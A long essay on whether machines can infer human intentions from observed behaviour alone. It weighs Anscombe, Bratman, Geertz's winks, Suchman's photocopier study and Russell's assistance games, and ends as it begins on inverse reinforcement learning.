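# Can machine learning infer human intention from observed behaviour alone? The anthropological case for dialogue

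## The argument and its terms

To help people, a machine needs some representation of what they want. One way to get it, which computer scientists have pursued since the late 1990s, is to infer it from records of what people do. Some anthropologists, and some philosophers with similar views, argue that such records leave out human intention. The same behaviour can reflect different intentions, and they hold that only dialogue with the person shows which. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, since "intention", "goal" and "preference" mean different things but are easily confused.

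In a well-known example from *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) described a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison to kill the party chiefs who live there with their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that better rulers will follow if they die, and he has told the man at the pump all of this. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. His arm also throws a shadow on a rockery which, from one spot, looks like a face. Anscombe asked what this man is doing. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page that reprints the passage, stresses that he is performing one action, of which many descriptions are true.

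A camera pointed at the pump would record the man's moving arm, his shadow, the clicking, and the water running into the cistern. If a chemist tested the water and a doctor examined the household, the evidence would also show that the man poisoned them, but not whether he meant to. Suppose three men work the same handle on different days. The first has heard nothing about the poison. The second, in a variation of Anscombe's own, knows but does not care, because he is only doing his job of pumping. The third knows and pumps in order to kill. Films of the three could be identical. A longer film would help a little, since a man who drinks from the cistern himself probably does not know what is in it. It would not distinguish the indifferent man from the assassin, because neither would drink the water.

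### Intention and its neighbours

Observed behaviour means a record of what a person does, made without addressing them. It can include speech, such as a tapped telephone call or the man's muttering to himself, picked up by a microphone near the pump. Dialogue differs because it is a two-way exchange in which the learner can ask its own questions and the person can answer, refuse, or correct the learner's interpretation.

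Intention means what a person is committed to doing, and for what purpose, under the description they themselves would accept. They need not have announced it, since an assassin who stays silent or lies about his intention still has one.

Intention can be confused with several related concepts, including goals and desires. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's actions aim at, whether or not the agent could say so. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, but it cannot accept or reject a description of what it is doing. Whether animals act intentionally in some other sense is still debated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* has a section on the question. A desire, unlike an intention, involves no commitment. Someone can spend months wanting clean teeth, and believing that only a dentist can clean them, without intending to see one.

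A preference is a ranking of options, which an observer usually infers from choices. A person who finds two holiday resorts equally attractive, but can afford only one holiday, ranks them equally. After settling on one, the person intends to go there but may still not prefer it to the other.

Foreseen side effects are harder to separate from intended results, as another version of the pump example shows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man is paid to pump water and carries on after he learns that it is poisoned. He neither intends nor desires the deaths, but the entry still counts him as poisoning the household *intentionally*. In English, awkwardly, people can be said to do things intentionally that they had no intention of bringing about. The distinction matters to a learner because the two men want different things, so if the water turned out to be clean,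 the assassin would look for another method and the paid man would have no reason to.

The last term is prediction. The sentence "I am going to fail this exam" can express either a forecast or an intention, and Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, shows that asking the speaker to justify it reveals which. A student who is forecasting will cite evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the course, while one who intends to fail will cite a reason for finding failure attractive, such as a wish to annoy his parents. Because the words are the same in both cases, a reader could not tell them apart from a transcript of that sentence alone, just as a viewer cannot tell the intention from the film of the pump.

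### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe built her account of intention on that kind of request, proposing that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense used to ask for the agent's reason for acting. In other senses, the answer may be evidence or a cause, and Speaks gives an example of each. When someone remarks that the cafeteria is serving french fries, the answer "That's what the sign said" gives evidence. When the lights go out in a house, the answer that a fuse blew gives a cause. But when a man walks out of a lecture, the answer that he needed more coffee gives his reason. People can also move without having a reason. Anscombe imagined someone who knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped; he can explain why it happened, but he had no reason for doing it.

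The question "Why?" does not apply when the person can truthfully reply, "I was not aware I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. His single act of sawing is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and unintentional under "sawing Smith's plank". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with a single blow. "For no particular reason", however, is a good answer to "Why?", and the action may still be intentional.

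Asking "Why?" repeatedly shows how the descriptions of an action are ordered. The man is moving his arm to work the pump, and he is working the pump to fill the cistern. Each answer gives the intention with which he does what the previous answer described. The assassin fills the cistern to poison the household, and he poisons the household to bring better people to power. The man who knows nothing about the poison is only supplying water or earning his wages. Films of the two men are the same, although their answers differ.

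Anscombe held that the agent can answer because she has knowledge without observation. Someone writing on a blackboard knows what she is writing without looking, while anyone else has to look. Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows why this is more than a privileged view of the same facts. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in the basket. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. Any learner that works only from observed behaviour starts with a record like the detective's, which can be flawless and still contain nothing to show that the shopper picked up the wrong tin.

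Critics have found exceptions to the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. Speaks discusses someone who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and cannot tell until he checks whether the tenth has come out. If it has, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. This case is still consistent with a weaker principle, that anyone who acts intentionally is doing at least one thing he believes he is doing. Speaks considers self-deception a more serious problem, because people may have false beliefs about why they act. He sees no way for Anscombe's definition to avoid this problem.

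Anscombe is hard to cite in support of the claim that observers cannot know intention. She thought it a mistake to look for a man's intentions only in the contents of his mind, and wrote that the first thing to consider is what he actually does. An onlooker can tell without asking that a person in a chair is reading, and reading is usually what she intends to do. Anscombe also did not let people settle what they intended by choosing whichever description of their acts suited them. She pointed out that "I was not aware" may be a lie, and when she discussed the pumper who says he was only doing his job, she asked whether one can determine one's intentions just by saying what they are. The philosopher Rachael Wiseman ties Anscombe's book *Intention* to her public campaign against an Oxford honorary degree for Harry Truman, whose order to use the atomic bomb Anscombe called murder.

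### Bratman's plans

The pump example concerns what someone is doing now. People also intend to do things in the future, and the philosopher Michael Bratman centred his account on these intentions. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment that controls conduct, and people need such commitments because life is too complicated to think through afresh each day. Intentions settle questions and let people coordinate their other plans. In the *Action* entry's illustration, a traveller finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable, then ends the deliberation by deciding on Daytona Beach. The traveller can then book a hotel and work out how long to stay. None of this would work if the traveller reopened the decision every time it came to mind, so intentions have to resist reconsideration.

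An intention can exist before there is any behaviour to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention mentions a reviewer who intends to write about a book that he has not yet opened. Plans are also partial, and the planner fills in details as the time approaches, so some questions about next month's trip have no answer yet that anyone could discover by watching or asking. But people who are committed to a plan also do things that an observer can see. Hotel bookings, a cancelled dinner and a week marked off in a calendar together make Daytona Beach a very safe guess as the destination. Intentions are worth inferring because they have the stability that Bratman requires of them.

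The two philosophers disagree about what sort of thing an intention is. Bratman, like most theorists since the 1970s, treats it as a state of mind that helps explain the action. Anscombe's followers see no separate state behind the action, and think that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. If Bratman is right, an observer has to infer a hidden cause from its effects, as a doctor infers an infection. If Anscombe is right, an observer who truly understood what was going on at the pump would also understand the intention, but it is hard to say how much of the surrounding life that understanding must include. The working definition of intention takes the commitment from Bratman and the description that the agent would accept from Anscombe.

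### Learning from behaviour

The best-known statement of the opposing position comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell set out three principles for beneficial machines in *Human Compatible* (2019) and repeated them in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, and the second is that it starts out uncertain what they are. The paper gives the third as "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

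Russell's case for this starts with the usual way of building intelligent machines, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks people will almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed and faulty objective is dangerous. He adds that people may not be able to put their values into words, so behaviour looks like the better evidence. Anyone who argues for dialogue instead has to address this difficulty.

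In late 2022, Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* reported that many researchers considered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and infers what they want, the most promising path to alignment. The column expressed doubt that the method would work for ideas like kindness or truthfulness, which depend heavily on context. One of the successes it listed was a simulated backflip, which people taught by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the better attempt. This is closer to asking people what they want than to watching how they behave, since each choice answers a small question.

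Russell's own proposal goes well beyond observation. In what he calls an assistance game, a human and a robot share a single payoff. The robot does not know what it is, but in the basic version the human does. The robot begins with a probability for each payoff the human might have and revises these probabilities as the two interact. Because the human knows the robot is there, the human may act to teach it, which Russell describes as a two-way process. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk Russell gave at Oxford in February 2025, reports that the machine in such a game defers to the human, asks questions, and asks permission before doing anything the human might dislike. The machine also learns something about the payoff when it acts and nobody switches it off.

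"Behaviour" in Russell's third principle is thus broad enough to include the answers people give to a machine's questions. An argument that a learner needs dialogue therefore counts against the narrower hope that enough observed behaviour alone would do, but it does not refute Russell's principle and may even support the assistance game. Russell also writes about preferences rather than intentions. The example of the traveller with the tied ranking showed that the two can differ, so a machine might in principle learn a person's preferences well and still mistake what the person intends on a given afternoon.

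### The argument in four steps

The following argument against that narrower hope is a reconstruction that combines claims several authors in philosophy and anthropology made separately.

1. The same behaviour fits several intentions.
2. What decides between them is the meaning of the act to the agent.
3. Only dialogue gives access to that meaning.
4. So a learner confined to observation cannot know the agent's intention.

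Step 1 is a claim of underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. This is easy to grant for a single episode. In an example from the *Action* entry, Larry goes to Gus the barber, where he can get a haircut and a bottle of cream soda. He may want both and still be going only for the haircut. We can't tell from one visit, but we might from many. If Larry stays at home whenever his hair is short, however thirsty he is, the soda begins to look irrelevant. Some philosophers hold that acting for one reason rather than another consists in such facts about what a person *would* do. On this view, Mary eats asparagus for her health if she would eat it even if it were not delicious, and would not eat it if it were unhealthy. Further behaviour bears on what a person would do, so the argument needs a stronger first step than Larry's single visit supports, namely that even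 a long record of behaviour in varied circumstances can fit rival intentions.

Step 2 draws on Anscombe, and anthropologists reach it separately through the difference between a wink and a twitch. The philosopher Donald Davidson would have partly disagreed. He argued that the desire and belief that really explain an action are the ones that caused it. On that view, the haircut is Larry's real reason because his desire for it, with the matching belief, caused him to go. An outsider might then trace the cause without consulting Larry. A defender of Step 2 can answer that the desire and belief are already Larry's ways of seeing things, so identifying the cause means saying what the visit meant to him. That answer follows almost automatically from the working definition of intention, which already refers to the description the agent would accept, so Step 2 is easy to grant but proves little by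 itself.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Steps 2 and 3 alone would yield the conclusion, and step 1 explains why anyone should believe that observation falls short. Step 3 does not follow from step 2. The claim that an intention depends on the agent's point of view is about what an intention is, and it leaves open how another person might find out about it. Speaks criticises Anscombe for the reverse inference, from how we learn about something to what it depends on. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but nobody concludes that electrons depend on the blips. Similarly, one can accept that the pumper's understanding of his act makes it a murder and still hope to discover that understanding from his bank statements, his letters and his refusal to drink the water.

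The word "only" in step 3 also combines two claims. The first is that dialogue gives access, which liars and self-deceivers call into question. The second is that nothing else does, and recorded speech is an obvious possible counterexample. If the man at the pump tells his wife over breakfast why he took the job, a learner with a hidden microphone gets the answer without asking him anything. The defender can reply that the learner has merely overheard someone else's dialogue and cannot follow up when the answer is unclear. This reply is fair, but it gives up the claim that a learner has to take part in the dialogue.

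### Three senses of "cannot"

The conclusion says that a learner confined to observation *cannot* know an intention, and the word can carry three strengths.

On the strongest version of the claim, inferring intention from observed behaviour alone is logically impossible, so it would be contradictory to suppose that anyone knew an intention this way. One clear case of such knowledge would refute this, and Anscombe's example of an onlooker who sees that a woman is reading seems to be one. A defender of the claim would have to deny that the onlooker knows the woman's intention, or say that the onlooker relies on past dialogue with other readers.

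A more technical sense concerns identifiability. An intention is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would single it out within a stated class of hypotheses. The idea has a simple form in the arithmetic of probability. Let *A* and *B* be two intentions and *D* the record. Then

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)]

The odds between the two intentions after watching equal the odds before watching, multiplied by how many times more probable the record is under one intention than under the other. If *A* and *B* make every possible record equally likely, that last factor is always 1, and no amount of film changes the odds. Whether this happens depends on the class of hypotheses and the kind of data. Film of the handle alone may never distinguish the paid man from the assassin, but film that continues after the employer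 stops paying them probably would.

In the weakest, practical sense, the claim is that learners that only watch make too many mistakes to rely on. This is a matter of degree, varies with the task, and is largely independent of identifiability. Suppose that 999 pumpers in every 1,000 want to fill a cistern, the other is an assassin, and nothing on film distinguishes them. A program that always guesses "filling the cistern" will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, although it will miss every assassin and the data identify nobody's intention. Conversely, two intentions may be distinguishable given unlimited data but too hard to tell apart in the twenty minutes of film available.

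## Why anthropologists say that watching is not enough

The best-known anthropological example of the gap between behaviour and intention is a single movement of an eyelid. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle devised it in the 1960s, in two essays about what a person who sits and thinks is doing. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), where he used it to explain what ethnographers, who live among a group of people and write about them, are trying to produce. He called this "thick description", Ryle's term for an account of an act that includes what it means to those involved, whereas a thin description gives only the movement.

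### Winks

Geertz described two boys who rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes, one because of an involuntary twitch and the other to signal to a friend. He wrote that someone who observed the movements alone, as a camera would, could not tell which was which. This only loosely supports step 1 of the argument, that the same behaviour fits several intentions, because the boy with the twitch has no intention. Geertz's claim is also limited to the movements themselves. An hour of film might distinguish the boys by showing one boy's eyelid fluttering every few seconds and the other boy's friend getting up to leave after a single wink.

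According to Geertz, the winker is communicating deliberately, to one person in particular, to convey a particular message, in a code that his society has established, and without the rest of the company knowing. Contracting his eyelids and winking are a single action, just as Anscombe's man at the pump performs a single action that has several true descriptions. This supports step 2, which says that the meaning of the act to the agent decides between the intentions. But part of that meaning comes from a public code that the winker did not invent and that a stranger can learn. Without such a code, closing one eye would not be a wink.

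A third boy then mocks the wink, which he thought clumsy, by imitating it for his friends. The winker and the parodist both act deliberately and use the same code, but one is conspiring and the other is ridiculing him, so the parody supports step 1 better than the twitch does. Geertz said that the movement is the same, yet he also expected the parodist to exaggerate it and perhaps add a grimace. The joke fails if his friends think he is really winking, so they must be able to recognise his intention without asking. Parody is therefore an awkward example for anyone defending step 3, the claim that only dialogue gives access to an act's meaning.

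If the parodist doubts his talent, he may practise winking at home in front of a mirror. What he is doing depends on a performance that has not happened yet, so his intention resembles the future plans that interested Bratman. A film of his eye would not distinguish him from a boy learning to wink sincerely, but a film of his whole week might, if it showed him watching the clumsy winker on Monday and entertaining his friends on Friday. If the film stopped on Thursday, before the performance, asking him would be by far the quickest way to find out what he was practising for.

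The original wink may have been a fake, meant to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that did not exist. In that case, the winker chose his behaviour to mislead anyone who watched, and he would probably lie to anyone who asked. His deception also changes the correct description of the boy at the mirror, who is now practising a parody of a fake wink. If that boy was fooled too, he would reject this description because he thinks he is mocking a real wink. A thick description can therefore include more than the agent intends, and interviewing the parodist would not reveal that the original wink was fake.

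Neither Ryle nor Geertz thought that intentions are hidden inside people's heads, and none of these variations shows that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that Ryle is usually read as having finished off Descartes's dualism of mind and body and proposed a form of behaviourism in its place. Geertz wrote that "culture is public because meaning is". He quoted Wittgenstein's remark that we can master a foreign country's language and still not understand its people, and not because we don't know what they are saying to themselves. Geertz thought outsiders fail to understand mostly because they are unfamiliar with the way of life in which the acts count as signs. One could reply that a learner might acquire that familiarity from a much wider record than a film of an eyelid.

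### A sheep raid

Geertz admitted that his example of the winks was a bit artificial, and he followed it with a story from his field notes. An informant had told him the story in 1968. It took place in the Moroccan highlands in 1912, soon after the French arrived. Robbers from a Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen, killed two of his visitors and took his goods. Cohen had a trade pact with the sheikh of another tribe, and by custom it entitled him to damages, called *'ar*, worth four or five times what he had lost. The French had outlawed these pacts, but a captain told Cohen unofficially that he could collect the damages at his own risk.

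Cohen, the sheikh and a few armed men went into rebel territory, seized the robbers' shepherd and drove off the flock. The robbers' tribe rode out ready to fight, saw who had taken the sheep, and offered to talk. After long negotiations, the two sides settled on 500 sheep, and Cohen walked through the flock choosing the best ones. When he got home, the French accused him of spying for the rebels, put him in prison and confiscated the sheep.

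A film of the raid would show armed men taking a flock, which could be either a theft or a claim for damages. The tribesmen knew about the robbery and the custom, so they seem to have understood the intention from the behaviour as soon as they saw who was making the claim. The French asked Cohen what was going on, and he told them truthfully that the sheep were his *'ar*, but they did not believe him.

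One informant's story, told 56 years later, is weak evidence, but it suggests that background knowledge may matter more than asking. A defender of dialogue can reply that the tribesmen acquired this knowledge over a lifetime of talking and dealing with their neighbours. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a learner needs to draw on dialogue at some point, which is a weaker claim than step 3. It leaves open whether the learner has to talk to this person about this act.

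### Passing for a native

Geertz rejected the idea that a culture is just the pattern of behaviour an observer can record in a community. He aimed more of his criticism at a newer school, which its members called ethnoscience, componential analysis or cognitive anthropology, and which had developed partly in reaction to that idea. Its leading figure, Ward Goodenough, defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to act in ways its members find acceptable. On this view, describing a culture meant writing out a system of rules, which Geertz called an ethnographic algorithm. Anyone who followed the rules could pass for a native, apart from physical appearance.

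Geertz noticed that this ambition led to endless debates about whether a given set of rules captured what people really thought or was only a clever simulation, "logically equivalent but substantively different". This problem is deeper than that of the winks, because two sets of rules might prescribe the same conduct in every situation and still imply different thoughts in the people who follow them. If so, observing more conduct would not show which set was right, and a learner could pass for a native with either. The remark points to the stronger version of step 1 that the argument needs, in which even a long and varied record fits rival intentions. But Geertz made it in passing, about taxonomies and tables, and did not show how often such equivalents exist.

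He also objected that rules are not actions. Playing the violin requires skill, knowledge, a suitable mood and a violin, but none of these is violin playing. Similarly, knowing how to wink is different from winking. A learner could use a complete rule book for winks to find out which messages a boy can send with his eyelid, but not which one he is sending now, or whether he is sending one at all.

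Geertz wanted to converse with people, in a broad sense that included much more than talk. He did not want to become a native or to mimic one, which he thought would appeal only to "romantics or spies". Unlike a spy, who succeeds if nobody notices him, someone trying to converse has to respond to what other people do, and they can let him know when he has misunderstood.

The ethnoscientists Geertz disagreed with also questioned their informants at length about how they classified plants, illnesses or relatives. Geertz also valued observation. He criticised colleagues who studied symbols as a closed system, and insisted that "behavior must be attended to, and with some exactness". He described the analysis of culture as guessing at meanings, assessing the guesses and drawing conclusions from the better ones. A statistician could accept that description, and it does not rule out a machine doing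 the guessing. But near the end of the essay, Geertz wrote that he had never been impressed by claims that computer engineering, among other advanced methods, would let us "understand men without knowing them", though he gave no separate argument for this.

### Taking part and talking

Ethnographers watch people, but they also interview them, ask what they call their relatives, trace who owns which land and count the members of households. Geertz explained that ethnographers depend on informants because, with few exceptions, they do not take part in the events they study and have access only to the small part that their informants can help them understand. The sheep raid is an extreme case, because Geertz was not there and had only another person's account.

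Fieldworkers who take part in local life can test their interpretations by making mistakes, which they cannot do by watching or interviewing alone. A newcomer who winks at the wrong person or repays a gift too quickly learns from the reaction, and neighbours can correct the newcomer. Such situations might not arise in months of watching. Geertz valued "participant observation" to the extent that it led anthropologists to treat their informants as persons. But he also called it the discipline's "most powerful source of bad faith", because it tempted anthropologists to forget their odd position and imagine that they were more than interested visitors.

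A few years later, other anthropologists argued that Geertz had not taken conversation seriously enough. In a 1979 essay calling for a "dialogical anthropology", Dennis Tedlock pointed out that fieldwork consists largely of talk between two parties, but that most of this talk is missing from the published book, in which the anthropologist speaks alone. Kevin Dwyer tried to correct this in *Moroccan Dialogues* (1982) by printing his conversations with a Moroccan villager, including his own questions, so that readers could see what had prompted each answer. In *Tuhami* (1980), a book about a Moroccan tilemaker who believed he was married to a she-demon, Vincent Crapanzano treated the life story Tuhami told him as something their meetings had helped to shape.

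In "On Ethnographic Authority" (1983), the historian James Clifford put these experiments in context by examining how ethnographers persuade readers that they know their subject. One way is to emphasise that they were there. Another, which Clifford associated with Geertz, is to interpret a culture as a text, which tends to remove both the fieldworker and the particular people who spoke to him from the account. Printing the dialogue restores them, but Clifford warned that the author still controls the account by selecting and arranging what both parties said.

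If the dialogical anthropologists are right, people form some meanings partly in conversation, so a learner may have no complete meaning to extract beforehand. This is plausible for a man telling his life story to a foreigner, perhaps for the first time. It is also plausible for plans, which Bratman described as partial. Someone who has never considered where to live in old age may form an intention only when a friend asks. It is much less plausible for the assassin at the pump, who made up his mind long before anyone could question him.

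The idea is also a problem for step 3, which says that dialogue gives access to what an act means to the agent. If a conversation helps to create that meaning, then an observer who only watched did not miss an existing meaning, and a different questioner might have produced a different answer. Attitudes to questions also vary, since anthropologists report that some peoples think one cannot or should not say what is in another person's mind.

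### Suchman's photocopier

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) is the most detailed study of what happens when a machine is used to infer people's intentions from a narrow record of their behaviour. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), examined how people used a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Her research report became a widely read book in 1987. In a 1986 talk, later published as *Talk with Machines* (2021), she said that PARC employed about 200 computer scientists and two anthropologists.

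Xerox had a commercial reason to be interested. As Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading*, customers who could work only three or four of a copier's functions had little reason to prefer it to a competitor's machine with the same functions. More detailed instructions tended to overwhelm people, and someone is said to have suggested a second set of instructions to explain the first. Lloyd (2009), in *lucy suchman on framing technology*, reports a story from a talk by Suchman. Xerox's advertising had promised that users only had to push the green button, but her team filmed two famous computer scientists who spent an hour and a half at a new copier and filled the room with paper without making one two-sided copy.

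The company turned to "expert help systems" that would guide users through a job. Fikes (1983), in *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, outlined a PARC design in which the copier would get a description of the task from the user, decide how to do it, and direct the user through the steps. Suchman's report describes a similar idea behind the system she studied. The system's designers assumed that what people say and do reflects an underlying plan, and that a machine could therefore make sense of their actions by recognising the plan.

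The system could detect only button presses and some changes in the copier itself, such as a cover opening or closing. It had no record of what people said, what they looked at, or what they considered and decided against. A University of Cologne summary, also called *Plans and Situated Actions*, explains that the system used the actions it detected to guess the user's plan, then used that plan to interpret the user's later actions. If the guess was wrong, the later actions could easily seem to confirm it.

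Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time. They worked in pairs, so they had to explain to each other what they thought was going on. They read the instructions aloud, argued about which part of the copier a word referred to, and wondered whether the last step had worked. Her transcripts had four columns. Two separated the user behaviour the machine could detect from everything else the users said and did. The other two showed what the machine displayed and the designers' reason for displaying it. Reading across the columns shows where the machine's responses did not fit the users' understanding of the situation.

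She described two kinds of breakdown. In a "false alarm", users think they have made a mistake when they have not. On a "garden path", they make a mistake but get no sign of it. An invented case, simpler than anything on her tapes, shows how the first can lead to the second. Suppose two people want to copy a bound report, page by page. They follow the displayed instruction to place the original on the glass and press Start, and a copy comes out. The same instruction then appears again. The designers meant it for page two, but one of the users says, "We just did that. It can't have worked," which is a false alarm.

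The users put page one back on the glass and press Start again. The machine detects the button press that its plan predicted, counts page two as finished, and displays the instruction for page three, which misleads the users. The machine's record would be the same whether they had copied page one twice or copied pages one and two, so it gives no evidence about which happened. Anyone standing beside the copier would have known what had gone wrong as soon as one of them spoke.

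So the case shows only that *thin* observation fails. A microphone and a camera above the glass would have recorded the missing evidence. Suchman herself worked out what the users were trying to do by studying recordings of them. It helped that they worked in pairs and talked, since a person working alone in silence would have been much harder to follow, but like the eavesdropper with the hidden microphone, she did not have to take part in the conversation.

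The help system also shows that asking questions is not enough for dialogue. If a machine asks the user to describe the job at the beginning, but the user cannot later tell it that it has misunderstood, the description may do more harm than good, because the machine will go on interpreting everything in light of that description.

A more recent system had a much better view but made a similar mistake. *Scale and the Gaze of a Machine* (Beckwith and Sherry, 2020) describes cameras that watched technicians in a factory. Developers had trained the system to recognise the steps of each procedure. During one observation, a colleague interrupted an experienced technician with a problem, and he solved it before going back to the procedure. Helping colleagues was part of his job, but the system could register only that the expected step was taking too long. Some managers wanted to know about every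 such departure from the procedure, and Beckwith and Sherry, who work at Intel, had to explain why the managers should not always see what the system recorded.

They call this a failure of description, and doubt that anyone could train such a system on all the correct things a technician might do. Their evidence comes from a model that could recognise only the steps it had learned. A current model trained broadly on images and text would probably recognise that one technician was helping another. This again suggests that the record, or the means of interpreting it, was too limited.

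### Plans and repair

Suchman argued more generally from the copier that people use plans as resources when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. She compared plans to maps. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, and a plan can be vague because the person carrying it out will see what the situation requires. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she said that a plan is something "you refer to along the way". The expert system had so little access to what people were doing that it could not follow them by assuming they were carrying out a plan.

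Suchman's report opens by comparing two kinds of navigator, an example she took from the anthropologist Gerald Berreman's summary of work by Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to his objective at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman thought that all action, including the European's, is to some extent like the Trukese navigator's.

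Like Suchman, Bratman thought that plans were partial, but he gave them a larger role in controlling conduct. On Suchman's view, a learner that correctly inferred someone's plan would still need to know more to predict the next move. Her view also implies that asking has limits. The navigator from Truk could tell a learner where he was going, but to find out how he steered, the learner would have to go with him and watch.

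Suchman wrote that behaviour is open to indefinitely many ascriptions of intent, and that "we never definitively determine the intent behind an action". This sounds very close to the strongest version of the case against observation, but she immediately added that members of a society usually attribute intentions to each other without difficulty. Her point was that words for intentions are typifications that cover an indefinite range of actions and situations, and do not pick out a precise cause. This applies to conversation as much as to silent behaviour, so it gives no special support to step 3.

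In her account, conversation gives people a way to detect and repair misunderstandings. She borrowed an example from the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, in which a lecturer sees the audience frown and explains the last point again. The audience changes what the lecturer says next without speaking. A help system that responds only to buttons cannot make this kind of correction. On this view, dialogue is valuable because people can correct each other without direct access to each other's minds.

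Suchman's report also includes a warning about dialogue. Harold Garfinkel, another sociologist, told students that a counsellor in the next room would answer yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. In fact, the answers were random. One student asked whether he should come to school every evening after supper to study, received a "no", and reported that the counsellor had advised against it. When answers contradicted each other, students decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind, or that he had a deeper purpose. They were attributing intentions to random answers. The exchange had the form of a dialogue but lacked the means of correction that Suchman considered essential, because the counsellor could not explain himself or object to the students' interpretations.

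### Recent versions of the argument

Anthropologists have since applied these arguments directly to artificial intelligence. In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder (2025) criticises what she calls "computational behaviorism", the assumption that machines can infer human values from observable behaviour and encode them in functions to optimise. She says this mistakes one culture's view of people, as rational individuals who maximise utility, for human nature. Her alternative draws on thick description, a term Geertz took from Ryle. She wants researchers to treat values as emerging from what people do together, rather than as preferences to be extracted.

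One of Schmer-Galunder's examples is gift-giving, which creates bonds and debts that a system focused only on efficiency would miss. Another is Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali. On the surface, the fights are a bloody form of gambling in which men risk more than seems sensible, but Geertz saw that they were also about status and masculinity. Schmer-Galunder adds that they had a political meaning, because they were illegal gatherings held when the government wanted to modernise the island.

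These examples show that a record of prices and wagers is too thin, but not that a richer record would fail too. Someone who watched a village for years could see who gives presents to whom, who returns them, and who takes offence when nothing comes back. At the cockfight, an observer could see that women do not take part and that many of the leading men are respected and politically active. The observer would have to know what to look for. Geertz learned a lot of that by living there and talking to people, but Schmer-Galunder does not test whether a learner with a comparable record could understand the fights without conversation.

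Her argument is also more about values and social meanings than intentions. A woman who brings her neighbour a cake may be strengthening a social bond, but under the working definition, her intention is to cheer him up if that is the only reason she would give. A learner could infer that intention correctly without knowing anything about how gifts maintain social bonds in the village. Schmer-Galunder also doesn't think that simply asking people is the answer. She cites the scholar Alondra Nelson's call for "thick alignment" and criticises thin alignment for relying on both observable behaviour and stated preferences. A questionnaire would therefore be thin too, even though people answer it in words.

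The Australian anthropologist Bruce Kapferer makes a more radical claim in a 2026 editorial for *Anthropology Today*. In a passage quoted in *anthropologist Kapferer on AI* (McCarty, 2026), he draws on his fieldwork on Sinhalese healing rituals to argue that genuine intelligence comes from "embodied participation, not disembodied processing". He says that taking part in a ritual together transforms people and their relationships, and that AI cannot achieve this.

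If Kapferer is right, dialogue would not be enough either, at least for a machine that exchanges only text. But the rituals support a claim about what transforms people, not about how to know what they intend. A patient may have to take part in a healing ritual to benefit from it, but a spectator who has seen many such rituals and knows that the patient is ill can understand that the others are trying to heal her. Kapferer himself thinks designers could narrow the gap between artificial and human intelligence, though not eliminate it, by coupling machine processing to human participation.

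## What has been proved about inferring goals from behaviour

A fuller record would have helped with most of the anthropologists' examples. The photocopier's help system had no microphone, and the film of the boy at the mirror would have needed to run until Friday. Computer scientists have asked what a learner could still get wrong from a complete record. They represent goals as numbers and behaviour as probabilities, so they have been able to prove some of the answers. Their theorems are about reward functions, which score outcomes or actions. A reward function is closer to a goal or a preference than to an intention in the full sense.

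### Reinforcement learning in reverse

In reinforcement learning, a machine, called the agent, learns to earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. Researchers usually model its situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step also earns a reward, which may be negative. A discount between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A policy gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. It is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total discounted reward on average.

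In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The learner knows the states, the actions, their effects and the discount, and observes the agent's behaviour or, in the most favourable version, the agent's whole policy. Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it back to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watched an optimal controller could recover the cost function it was minimising. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, hoping to infer people's utilities from their choices.

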